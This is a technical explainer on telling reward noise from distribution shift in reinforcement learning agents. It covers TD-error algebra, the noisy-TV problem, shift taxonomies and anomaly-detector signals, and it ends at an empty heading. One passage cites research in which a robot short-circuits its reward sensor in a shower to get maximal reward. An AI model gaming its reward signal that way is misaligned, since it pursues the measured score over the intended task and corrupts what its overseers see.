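# Telling reward noise from distribution shift when a reinforcement learning agent is surprised

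## Why a prediction error alone does not reveal its cause

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It repeats this process, often millions of times, and predicts how much reward it will receive in the future. Much of its learning consists of correcting those predictions when they are wrong.

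If a trained agent suddenly predicts badly, the errors may be a warning that something about its situation is wrong, but they may also be bad luck. A warehouse robot that got a low reward by chance should carry on, while one that has entered a hall it never saw in training should perhaps slow down or call for help. The size of the error is not enough to tell which of these happened, as a little algebra shows.

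### States, values and the TD error

The agent observes its situation, called the state s, and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action a. The action produces a reward r and leads to a next state s′. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the environment's rules are the probabilities of each reward and next state, which depend only on s and a.

An agent usually tries to maximize its total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a common method, the value of the next state, V(s′), is the largest Q among the actions available there. The agent has to estimate these values, with a table in small problems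 and a neural network in large ones. From here on, Q and V stand for the agent's estimates.

After each step the agent can check its old estimate against a slightly better informed one, because it has now seen one real reward. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

The part before the minus sign is the target, y. Suppose Q(s, a) is 18, the reward is 1, the next state has an estimated value of 20, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and the TD error is 19 − 18 = +1, so the step went slightly better than predicted. Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target by α times the error.

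Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace the idea to Richard Sutton's 1988 work and warn that "temporal difference error" can mean either the formula above or the change in the prediction from one update to the next, divided by α. The two are equal when predictions are stored in a table, but they differ in neural networks. When Rojas and Lee trained agents on the Atari game Breakout, the gap was wider for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. A detector needs the formula, because an agent that no longer learns makes no updates to measure. It also needs the error of each step, because deep learning code often averages the error over a batch of steps, which makes positive and negative errors cancel.

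### Noise, unfamiliarity and changed rules

The first cause of surprise is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small grid world where the agent loses a point per step and gains 10 for reaching a goal. The short route runs along a cliff, where wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. That route yields 4.8 points on average, while the safe detour always yields 4. Even with perfect estimates, an agent on the short route would sometimes fall, and each fall would produce a large TD error that more training cannot remove. Aleatoric uncertainty can come from random transitions, such as the wind, or from reward noise, which is random variation in the reward for the same state and action.

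An agent that has only ever used the detour has to extrapolate its estimates for the cliff path, so they may be badly off. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of data and that experience can reduce it. A state unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution.

The wind could also strengthen to 30% after training has ended. The agent would then have plenty of data about the cliff path, but all of it would be out of date. A check for unfamiliar places would miss the change because the path looks the same. Both this case and the unfamiliar path are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the process that generated the training data and the process the agent now faces. A shift can occur in any of five components of that process, and shifts in some of them don't warrant an alarm.

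Telling noise from lack of data is hard even for methods built to do it. Some agents learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of the average. Clements and colleagues point out that the spread of this distribution is a good measure of noise only near the training data. Far from the training data, the lack of data also distorts the spread.

### Splitting the mean squared error

Imagine that the agent could take the same action in the same state over and over, with its estimates frozen. The target y would vary from one repetition to the next, and Q(s, a) would not. Write m for the average target, E[y | s, a]. Then the TD error splits into two pieces:

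δ = (y − m) + (m − Q(s, a))

Squaring gives the square of each piece plus a cross term, 2(y − m)(m − Q(s, a)). The cross term averages to zero, because y − m averages to zero and the other factor is constant. What remains is

E[δ² | s, a] = Var(y | s, a) + (E[y | s, a] − Q(s, a))²

Suppose an episode ends with a reward of either 0 or 20, each equally likely, and the agent's estimate is 7. The prediction error is then −7 or +13, so the average squared error is (49 + 169) / 2 = 109. This is the sum of the reward's variance, 100, and the squared difference between the mean reward of 10 and the estimate of 7, which is 9.

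The result is an old one. *SBEED* (2017) credits the point about the extra variance term to Leemon Baird's work of 1995, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a version in which the reward is deterministic, so that only the randomness of the next state contributes. With random rewards as well, the first term is

Var(y) = Var(r) + γ²Var(V(s′)) + 2γCov(r, V(s′))

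This term represents the randomness, although random transitions affect it only through the agent's own value estimates, V. If V assigns the same number to every possible next state, random transitions add nothing to the error, and if V exaggerates the differences between those states, it exaggerates the noise. *SBEED* adds that the variance harms learning most where it differs widely between states and actions. The same unevenness means that a detector with a single error threshold will fire constantly in the noisiest states and hardly ever in the quiet ones.

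The second term is the square of the Bellman error, which is the average TD error. Lack of data, unfinished learning and a change in the rules can all increase this term, and the formula does not separate them. An estimate without data behind it is usually wrong. Learning can also be unfinished after several visits. For example, if the reward is always 10, an estimate that starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of the error each time is still 3.5 short after ten visits. A change in the rules moves the average target away from an estimate that used to be right.

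The two terms can in principle be measured separately. If the agent takes the same action twice from the same state, with independent outcomes, the noise averages out and the expected product of the two TD errors is exactly the second term. This is possible in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but a robot in a street gets only one outcome. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) makes the related point that estimating the Bellman error at any fixed state takes many observations, which an agent in an unfamiliar state lacks.

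### Three one-step cases

Three small cases show the algebra's consequences for a detector that measures only the size of the TD error. In cases A and B, the episode ends after the step, so the target is just the reward.

- **Case A.** The state is familiar. The reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the value estimate is 10, which is correct.
- **Case B.** The state is unfamiliar. The reward is always 10, and the value estimate is 5.
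- **Case C.** The state is unfamiliar. The agent's estimate is 40 for the current state and 40 for the next one, although no reward will ever come from either. The reward is 0 and γ is 0.99.

| Case | Error in the value estimate | Variance term | Squared average error | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 5 too low | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 40 too high | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

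No threshold on the squared error separates case A from case B. A lucky reward of 15 in case A gives a TD error of +5, the same as every visit in case B. Repeated visits would distinguish the cases, because the errors in A average out to zero and those in B stay at +5 until the agent learns. But on a first visit, the agent has only one error. A change in the rules can also produce a squared error of 25, for example when a reward that was always 10 drops to 5 and the estimate is therefore 5 too high.

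Case C is worse because the TD error is too small to trigger the detector. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so the TD error is −0.4, while the estimate is off by 40. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) explain that the Bellman error equals the value error at the current state minus γ times the expected value error at the next one, up to a choice of sign, so value errors in the same direction offset each other. In a two-state example with no rewards, they make the errors cancel exactly by setting the next state's value slightly higher than the current one's. In case C, that value would be about 40.4. They also construct the reverse case, in which a state's value is correct but its Bellman error is large because the next state's value is wrong, so an alarm can also flag the wrong state.

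The Bellman error only loosely constrains the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error can lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. Their experiments suggest that a lower Bellman error can accompany worse value estimates in practice. They trained value estimates for simulated robots with deterministic physics and policies, so the TD error contained no noise. One method minimised the TD error directly, and the other fitted the estimates to targets that it held fixed for a while. On the HalfCheetah robot, with data from the noisiest behaviour tested, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, against 144 for the other method. But its value error, as a fraction of the average true value, was twice as large, at 0.50 against 0.25. On the Humanoid robot, the direct method again had a far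 smaller Bellman error but a larger value error, at 0.63 against 0.10.

These experiments tested value estimation, not detection. The same study found a strong correlation between the two kinds of error when it compared value functions from a single training method, using data from the policy being evaluated. A rise in one agent's TD error is therefore worth attention, but a low TD error is poor evidence that the agent's estimates are sound.

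### Sources of error beyond noise and missing data

Researchers who study exploration met this ambiguity early, because some of them pay agents for making prediction errors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a method that rewards the agent for the error of one network in predicting the output of another, which is random and fixed. To justify the design they listed four sources of prediction error:

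1. **Amount of training data.** The predictor has seen few similar examples. They label this epistemic uncertainty.
2. **Stochasticity.** The quantity to predict is itself random. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
3. **Model misspecification.** Necessary information is missing, or the model is too limited to fit the target.
4. **Learning dynamics.** A good predictor exists within the model class, and training fails to find it.

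They wanted only the first, and noted that in practice all four occur together. Stochasticity contributes to the variance term of the decomposition, while lack of data and failed training contribute to the squared average. Misspecification can contribute to either. A network too small to represent the values leaves a steady bias that more data will not remove, but missing information tends to look like noise. If a robot cannot see whether a door is locked, the outcome of pushing it seems random, although a better sensor would make it predictable.

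The list omits changes in the rules. This hardly matters for exploration in a game with fixed rules, but it is a serious gap for a detector of distribution shift.

### The noisy TV

When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one. A popular solution is a curiosity bonus, which gives the agent extra reward wherever a dynamics model predicts badly. The model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the hope is that its errors mark unexplored places.

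In the noisy-TV thought experiment, an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error encounters a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the bonus never runs out and the agent has an incentive to keep watching. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. More data does not solve the problem, because even with a perfect dynamics model, the expected bonus for a random transition is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

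In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of +1, and everything else earned 0. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

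The television drastically slowed learning for both versions of the curiosity bonus tested, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Later accounts are often starker. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent that learns to switch channels forever, but Harri Edwards, one of the experimenters, told the news site Quartz in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that the agent could sometimes pull away when something in its surroundings was more interesting. The size of the effect is hard to state because the published evidence consists of learning curves, by default averaged over three runs.

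*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* reports results from a similar test, with 30 runs per method. Its agents searched random mazes and earned 10 points each time they reached the goal, while random pictures or static filled a quarter of their view. The table compares an ordinary agent with one that received a bonus for prediction error, both in an easier task and in one where the goal was harder to find.

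| Task | Agent | Score without TV | Scores with TV, five variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Ordinary | 27.0 | 8.5 to 11.6 |
| Easier | Prediction-error bonus | 23.8 | 6.9 to 10.5 |
| Harder | Ordinary | 8.6 | 6.1 to 8.7 |
| Harder | Prediction-error bonus | 11.2 | 3.8 to 6.0 |

In the easier task, both agents lost well over half their score. The ordinary agent had no bonus to chase, so most of its loss probably came from the clutter in its view. The harder task isolates the trap better, because the ordinary agent lost little or nothing there, while the agent with the bonus went from the better of the two to the worse. The trap also appeared without any television. In the study's mazes with scarce rewards, the agent with the bonus took to firing its weapon until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because each shot changed the picture in ways its model could not predict.

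*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) presents a more recent and more controlled version. Half of a 30 × 30 grid shows a new random pattern of 200 binary pixels on every visit, which no model can predict with an average error below about 7.07. The other half is fully learnable. When the agent's bonus came from raw prediction error, its model still had an error of 7.11 on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, so it had learned almost nothing there. An older scheme from 1991 reduced that error to 2.94. Remedies of this kind estimate the noise or reward progress in prediction, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) does.

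Measuring novelty instead of prediction error does not entirely solve the problem, because static also produces pictures that the agent has never seen before. OpenAI described random network distillation as immune to the noisy TV because its prediction target is not random, but *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent using this method spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy TV as an agent trained by a goal-directed method. Since noise can make a state look unfamiliar, the causes of surprise can overlap.

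All of these experiments concern predictions of what the agent will see. A television that doesn't affect reward need not disturb the TD error once the value estimates ignore the screen. Random rewards, however, can trap an agent that seeks out TD errors. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) designed an agent that explores by seeking large TD errors. They acknowledge that it may learn the expected reward correctly and still get stuck, because the randomness keeps producing errors. Such an agent could return indefinitely to the state in case A, where the absolute error would average about 4 if the rewards were normally distributed. In case C, the error would be only 0.4, even though the estimate is off by 40.

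## Deciding which changes should raise an alarm

The designer of a detector first has to decide which changes it should report. A robot's wheels wear down a little every day, and an alarm each time would be useless, but a failed brake should trigger one at once. Researchers make this choice differently, so two detectors with the same label may respond to different changes.

### Five components that can shift

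Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into parts. To the state, action, reward and next state they add an observation o, which is what the agent perceives of the state and may be incomplete or wrong. The probability of the whole step is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

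where the bar means "given". The five factors correspond to five components: initial states, observations, policy implementation, transitions and rewards. The first factor is a separate component only at the start of an episode, because later states result from the transitions. A shift occurs when at least one of the five mechanisms changes.

Wibowo and colleagues trained agents in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. Each agent saw a small patch of the grid around itself and could move in four directions or stay put. After 250 of 400 training episodes, the researchers changed only one component.

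| Component | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Observations | The agent sees the patch correctly | The contents of the patch are off by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | The agent chooses between actions using exact scores | The agent uses rounded scores |
| Transitions | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
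| Rewards | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

Policy implementation is how hardware and software run a policy, as opposed to what the agent has learned. It can change when engineers compress a network to fit on a smaller chip. The new rewards alter the task, although they look like only a change of scale. The penalty for ten moves now cancels out the reward for reaching the target, whereas before it would have taken 100,000 moves.

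Which change did more damage depended on the agent. For DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, the average success rate fell from 96% to 44% when the observations became faulty, but only to 80% when the obstacles began to move. For PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, it fell from 73% to 46% with moving obstacles and rose slightly, to 76%, with faulty observations. These are averages over five runs of agents that kept learning, and the runs varied a lot. Still, the results give a designer little reason to assume that a change in one component is always more dangerous than a change in another.

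The taxonomy defines a shift as a change in the mechanism, so data that merely look new don't count. Obstacles that always move by the same rule produce new scenes at every step, but there is no shift until the rule changes. Wibowo and colleagues also exclude differences that come only from the agent's own learning. If an updated policy leads an agent onto a cliff path that it rarely visited in training, no component has changed. Research on learning from fixed datasets calls this a distribution shift. That broader usage suits a detector better, because the old policy helped to generate the training data and the agent's estimates for the path are unreliable whether or not a component has changed.

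In the gridworld, the researchers knew which component had changed because they had changed it. A deployed detector has only the interaction data, and Wibowo and colleagues leave the identification of an unknown source to future research. In one of their examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Then the two probabilities swap, and at the same time the camera begins to mirror the scene. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so the distribution of its first observations is the same even though two components have changed. The changes can be detected only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

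### Conflicting definitions of out-of-distribution

The taxonomy builds on a proposal in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) to describe changes by the elements of the Markov decision process. The taxonomy has not settled what "out-of-distribution" means. Reinforcement learning has no labels like those that define an image classifier's known categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning the term concerns the agent's interactions with its environment.

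Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, wrote that the field had no common understanding of "out-of-distribution". They used the term only for severe changes to the decision process that alter its transitions. They excluded sensor noise because it doesn't change the environment's dynamics and, in their view, established methods already handle it.

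Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this left no good name for faults in what the agent observes. They proposed the term "sensory anomaly" for one that changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics, and "semantic anomaly" for one that changes the transitions. Both can happen together, as when a self-driving car enters a hailstorm and the ice disturbs its cameras and makes the road slippery. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) adopted these terms in *DEEDEE*.

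Benchmark results give a practical reason to include sensor faults. Wibowo and colleagues cite results from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark for an agent controlling the simulated HalfCheetah robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the agent's total reward by 84% when it affected the observations and by 34% when it affected the actions. Noise with the same standard deviation may not disturb observations and actions equally, but a monitor that ignored the observations would have missed a severe failure.

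The split between sensory and semantic anomalies doesn't cover changed rewards, and experiments often leave them out too. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, none of which changes the reward.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) gives another definition of what a detector should flag. Its environment-based category covers changed transitions. Its state-based category covers states that the agent rarely met in training, but also states whose outcomes are highly random. A detector that follows this definition should fire at aleatoric uncertainty, which a detector meant to separate noise from shift should ignore.

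A definition also has to say how large a change must be to warrant an alarm. Haider and colleagues altered body masses, actions and forces in simulated robots. Changes of about 1% lowered the total reward by at most 1% on average, and they argued that nobody should expect an alarm for changes that small. Changes of up to 100% lowered the reward by 15% on HalfCheetah, but by only 2% on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, because the agent compensated for them.

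The CartPole changes deserve an alarm if its purpose is to show that the environment no longer matches the training data, but not if its purpose is to show that the agent is failing. An early warning of a mismatch may be valuable because the agent might not cope with a further disturbance. Haider and colleagues expected an alarm for severe changes, but they set aside cases in which the process changes drastically and the reward stays the same.

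### Four reward cases

Different changes in the reward are easy to confuse. Take case A again, where the reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the value estimate is correct. After deployment, any of the following could be true.

| Situation | Mean of observed rewards | Standard deviation | Average TD error | Mean squared TD error | Shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable noise | 10 | 5 | 0 | 25 | No |
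| Noisier rewards | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Lower average reward | 5 | 5 | −5 | 50 | Yes |
| Reward sensor stuck at 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, in the observed reward |

Stable noise is not a shift, even when a single error is large. A reward of 0 gives a TD error of −10, but such rewards are as common now as they were in training.

An increase in reward noise is a distribution shift even if the mean reward stays the same. The value estimate is then still correct, and an agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to act differently. An alarm can still be useful if a single bad outcome would do serious harm or if the extra noise could come from a failing part.

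A lower average reward makes the value estimate wrong, but not necessarily the policy. If every reward in the task halves, the best policy stays the same, but if only this reward drops, another action may now be better. An agent that no longer learns will act as before in either case. The mean squared error is the same as for the noisier rewards, so only the average error distinguishes a lower average reward from added noise.

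When a reward sensor is corrupted, the agent receives the wrong rewards even though the task has not changed. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward from the observed one. They consider corruption harder to deal with than ordinary noise because the observed reward may be biased, in which case averaging does not recover the true reward. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

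If such a fault begins after training, it usually changes the distribution of observed rewards and can look like either of the other two shifts. The fault can also make the TD errors disappear, as the stuck sensor does, so a detector should check for errors that are too small as well as too large. If the shower fault was already there in training, there is no shift, and the TD errors look normal because the agent has learned to predict the false reward.

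Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent cannot tell from observed rewards alone whether those rewards are corrupted. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot observes 0.9 in the shower and 0.2 for baking a cake. The sensor may be accurate, or the true rewards may be 0.1 and 0.8 and the sensor may report one minus the true value. Both possibilities produce identical data, so the robot needs other information. One remedy is to include some states, perhaps in the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that the sensor works.

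### What the agent can record after deployment

Mittag and colleagues give their detectors a full record of each step, which contains the observed state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. Logging the action the agent commanded separately from the one the machine carried out helps, since a stuck motor can make them differ.

The reward is often missing from the record, because the simulator or person that supplies it in training may not be available later. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The task and the rewards the supervisor would give stay the same, but the agent no longer receives those rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a household robot with the same problem, which waters plants while the owners are away.

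A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes tasks with hidden rewards from tasks in which rewards are mostly zero but always visible. If the software records 0 for each missing reward in case A, every visit produces a TD error of −10 and a false alarm. If it fills in the agent's own prediction instead, the error is always zero, which would hide any real change.

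Some rewards arrive late. For example, a warehouse robot may not receive its reward for picking the right items until the evening. The TD errors are then useful for reviewing the day but come too late to trigger an emergency stop. Until the reward arrives, there is no TD error, so a detector has to rely on states, actions and transitions.

### Signals and their blind spots

Four signals cover most of what a detector can measure. Reward error is the received reward minus the predicted reward. Ensemble disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several models trained for the same task. State density measures how common the current state was in training. Transition error is the distance between the next state a dynamics model predicted and the actual next state.

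The table shows which signals could in principle respond to each change, for an agent that has stopped learning. "Indirect" means the signal responds only if the change also leads to unfamiliar states or actions, or to outcomes with different rewards.

| Change | Reward error | Ensemble disagreement | State density | Transition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New initial states | Indirect | Yes, if unfamiliar | Yes, if unfamiliar | Indirect |
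| Faulty observations | Indirect | Yes, if they look unfamiliar | Yes, if they look unfamiliar | Yes, if they do not fit the action |
| Policy implementation | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Transitions | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Yes |
| Average reward | Yes | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** |
| Reward variance | Yes, in its spread | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** |
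| Reward sensor fails after training | Yes, if the observed rewards change | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** |
| Reward sensor faulty since training | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** | **Blind spot** |
| Unfamiliar states, no component changed | Indirect | Yes | Yes | Indirect |

Ensemble disagreement and state density miss so many changes because neither uses the outcome of the action. If a familiar action in a familiar state has a different result than before, both scores stay the same until the agent reaches an unfamiliar state.

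Haider and colleagues measured each signal by its AUROC, here the probability that a disturbed step scores higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance). Under severe changes to CartPole, a score based on transition error reached 0.96, while the variance among the same models' predictions reached 0.49. The researchers suspect that the models often made similar mistakes with high confidence. A simple density score reached only 0.39 because the agent corrected for the disturbance and stayed in familiar states. On HalfCheetah, where the agent coped less well, the same density score reached 0.69.

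Observations can also be wrong without looking unusual. One disturbance in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues replaces each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation looks normal on its own, so a density score cannot detect the problem, but a dynamics model may detect that the observation does not fit the last action.

A change in how the policy is implemented can escape all four signals. If rounding makes the agent choose a different but familiar action, the next state and reward still match what the models predict for that action. Running the original policy on the same observation and comparing the two choices can reveal the change directly. When rewards are missing, the table loses its reward-error column, and neither a similar check nor the remaining signals can detect a change in the rewards' average or variance.

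## Estimating how much error is ordinary noise

Whether an error of 6 is unusual depends on the state. If errors in a state are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5, an error of 6 is 1.2 standard deviations from zero, and about 23% of errors are at least that large. If the standard deviation is 1, the same error is 6 standard deviations from zero, and noise alone would produce one that large about once in 500 million steps.

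The standardised error makes this comparison at every step. It divides the TD error by the spread σ that is normal for the state and action:

z = δ / σ(s, a)

A single threshold on z then works in both noisy and quiet states. As noted earlier, a detector should still keep the sign of z and also check for values that are too small.

In a small problem, the designer can estimate the standard deviation σ by keeping a table of past errors for each state and action. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate is typically off by about 24% after ten visits and 5% after 200. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs a network that estimates σ from similar states.

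### A network that predicts a mean and a variance

The usual design is a network with two outputs for each input x, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Here x is the state and action, and the outcome y is the target, r + γV(s′). Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predictions gave the actual outcomes a high probability. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace the approach to work by Nix and Weigend in 1994. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

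L = ½ Σ [ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) ]

The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises variances that are too small for the errors. In case A, where the reward has a standard deviation of 5, the squared error averages 25. A predicted variance of 1 gives an average loss of 12.5 per step, a variance of 100 gives 2.43, and a variance of 25 gives the minimum, 2.11. The network therefore learns the size of the noise without needing labels for it.

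For a given mean, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the squared error, whatever the error's cause. Suppose the reward is always 10 and training has stalled with μ at 5. The squared error is 25, so the best variance for that mean is also 25. The network then outputs its own error as noise variance, so z is 1 at every visit.

Training can get stuck with a poor estimate of the mean and a high predicted variance. The loss corrects the mean by an amount proportional to (y − μ)/σ², so an error of 5 produces a correction of 5 when the variance is 1 but only 0.2 when it is 25. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes the resulting cycle, in which a high variance accounts for the errors of a poor mean and then keeps the mean from improving. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation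 with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, weaken the effect by multiplying each data point's loss by a power of its predicted variance. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains the mean and the variance separately, and reports that joint training tends to overestimate the noise and works poorly when data are scarce.

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see this problem when they trained until the mean had converged. They stress the opposite problem, that a large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The training errors then approach zero, and so do the predicted variances. A detector using such a network would constantly raise false alarms. For example, if the true standard deviation is 5 and the learned one is 0.5, an ordinary error of 6 gets a z-score of 12.

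Their remedy is to train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on data not used to train the mean. They also found that many older methods work well once their variances are corrected using held-out data. In a test on the free energy of molecules, the new method reached an average loss of −3.16, against −2.90 for the best rival (lower is better), but it did worse than several rivals on another molecular property.

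A network trained only to predict averages may also discard information needed to estimate the variance. For example, a delivery robot might earn the same average reward on wet and dry floors, but with more variation on wet ones. Predicting the average doesn't require the network's last layer to represent wetness. Jordahn and colleagues therefore give the variance estimator the outputs of earlier layers, which retain more information about the input.

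For an agent that has finished learning, the designer can freeze the value estimates, record new episodes under normal conditions, and fit the average and variance of the TD error for each state and action. Subtracting the fitted average before dividing by σ removes the effect of any steady bias in the value estimates, which would otherwise inflate σ. The bias is a flaw in the agent, but it was there before deployment, so it is not a sign of change.

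### Quantiles of the return

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the spread of the return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. It does this by learning the return's whole distribution instead of only the mean, Q(s, a), that an ordinary agent learns.

The agent can represent the distribution of returns by its quantiles. The 90% quantile is the number that 90% of returns fall below. To learn it, the agent compares its estimate with a sampled return. If the sample is higher, the agent raises the estimate by 0.9 of a small step, and if it is lower, the agent lowers the estimate by 0.1 of a step. These changes cancel out on average when 10% of samples lie above the estimate, so the estimate settles near the 90% quantile. The agent does not have to wait for the end of an episode, because it can build samples from the reward and the quantiles it has learned for the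 next state.

Quantiles can describe noise that a mean and a variance describe badly. On the windy cliff path, most trips end well and a few end in a fall. The returns form a large cluster of good values and a small, distant cluster of bad ones, and no symmetric curve fits both. A detector can use the quantiles to recognize a fall as rare but normal, and to flag a moderately bad return that lands in the gap between the clusters.

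The return can vary even when nothing in the environment is random. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) studies deterministic environments in which all the variation comes from an agent that chooses its actions at random. A spread of returns learned under one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

Papers in this field also use similar terms for different distributions. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier work called the distribution of returns a "value distribution". *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses similar words for a distribution of average returns. In its example, the agent does not know the probability of a transition. Each possible probability implies a distribution of returns, whose average is a single value. The spread of returns within one distribution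 is aleatoric, while the spread of these values across the possible probabilities is epistemic. Only the aleatoric spread belongs in the denominator of z.

### One step or the whole return

The spread of the return is usually the wrong denominator for a TD error, because it includes randomness that has not happened yet. Suppose an agent receives a reward at every step, forever, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The rewards are independent, every next state has the same value, and γ is 0.99. The target then has a standard deviation of 5, but the variance of the return is

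25 (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 25 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 1,256

and its standard deviation is about 35. If a reward of −10 arrives, the TD error is −20. That is 4 standard deviations of the target but only 0.6 standard deviations of the return, so a detector that used the return would overlook it.

The mismatch is even larger in a corridor that leads to a lottery. If the corridor has no rewards or randomness, every TD error in it should be zero, yet the return from the corridor is highly uncertain. The reverse mistake is to divide the difference between a whole episode's return and the agent's initial prediction by the spread of one-step errors. This causes false alarms because the result will often look extreme even when nothing has changed.

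Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, builds a learning algorithm on this distinction. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the two quantities are

- **Whole return:** Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′), where Z(s′, a′) is itself random.
- **One step:** Y(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′), where Q(s′, a′) is the average return from the next state and action.

*One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formally defines the one-step version, which averages out all randomness after the first transition. The remaining randomness includes reward noise, the random choice of the next state and, in Özalp's algorithm, the random choice of the next action. The detector's σ should describe the same target as its TD error. Q-learning's target uses the best next action instead of a random one, so σ should not include randomness from that choice there.

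Özalp's network outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ for each state and action and learns them with the Gaussian loss. To keep the agent from overestimating values, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of σ from the next state's value when it computes the target. It had the highest final score in four of nine simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. On the hardest walking task it scored 160, against 57 for the next-best method, but on the standard HalfCheetah task it scored slightly lower than a method that learns the whole return distribution.

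Those results show that a one-step spread can be learned during training and can be useful. The comparisons measure scores and errors in the value estimates, so they don't show that σ matches the real noise. Özalp also argues that the agent's own learning makes the targets vary, even in a deterministic environment. A σ from the training period therefore includes variation that disappears when learning stops, and a detector that kept using it would flag too few errors. The designer should fit σ again after freezing the agent.

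### Heavy tails

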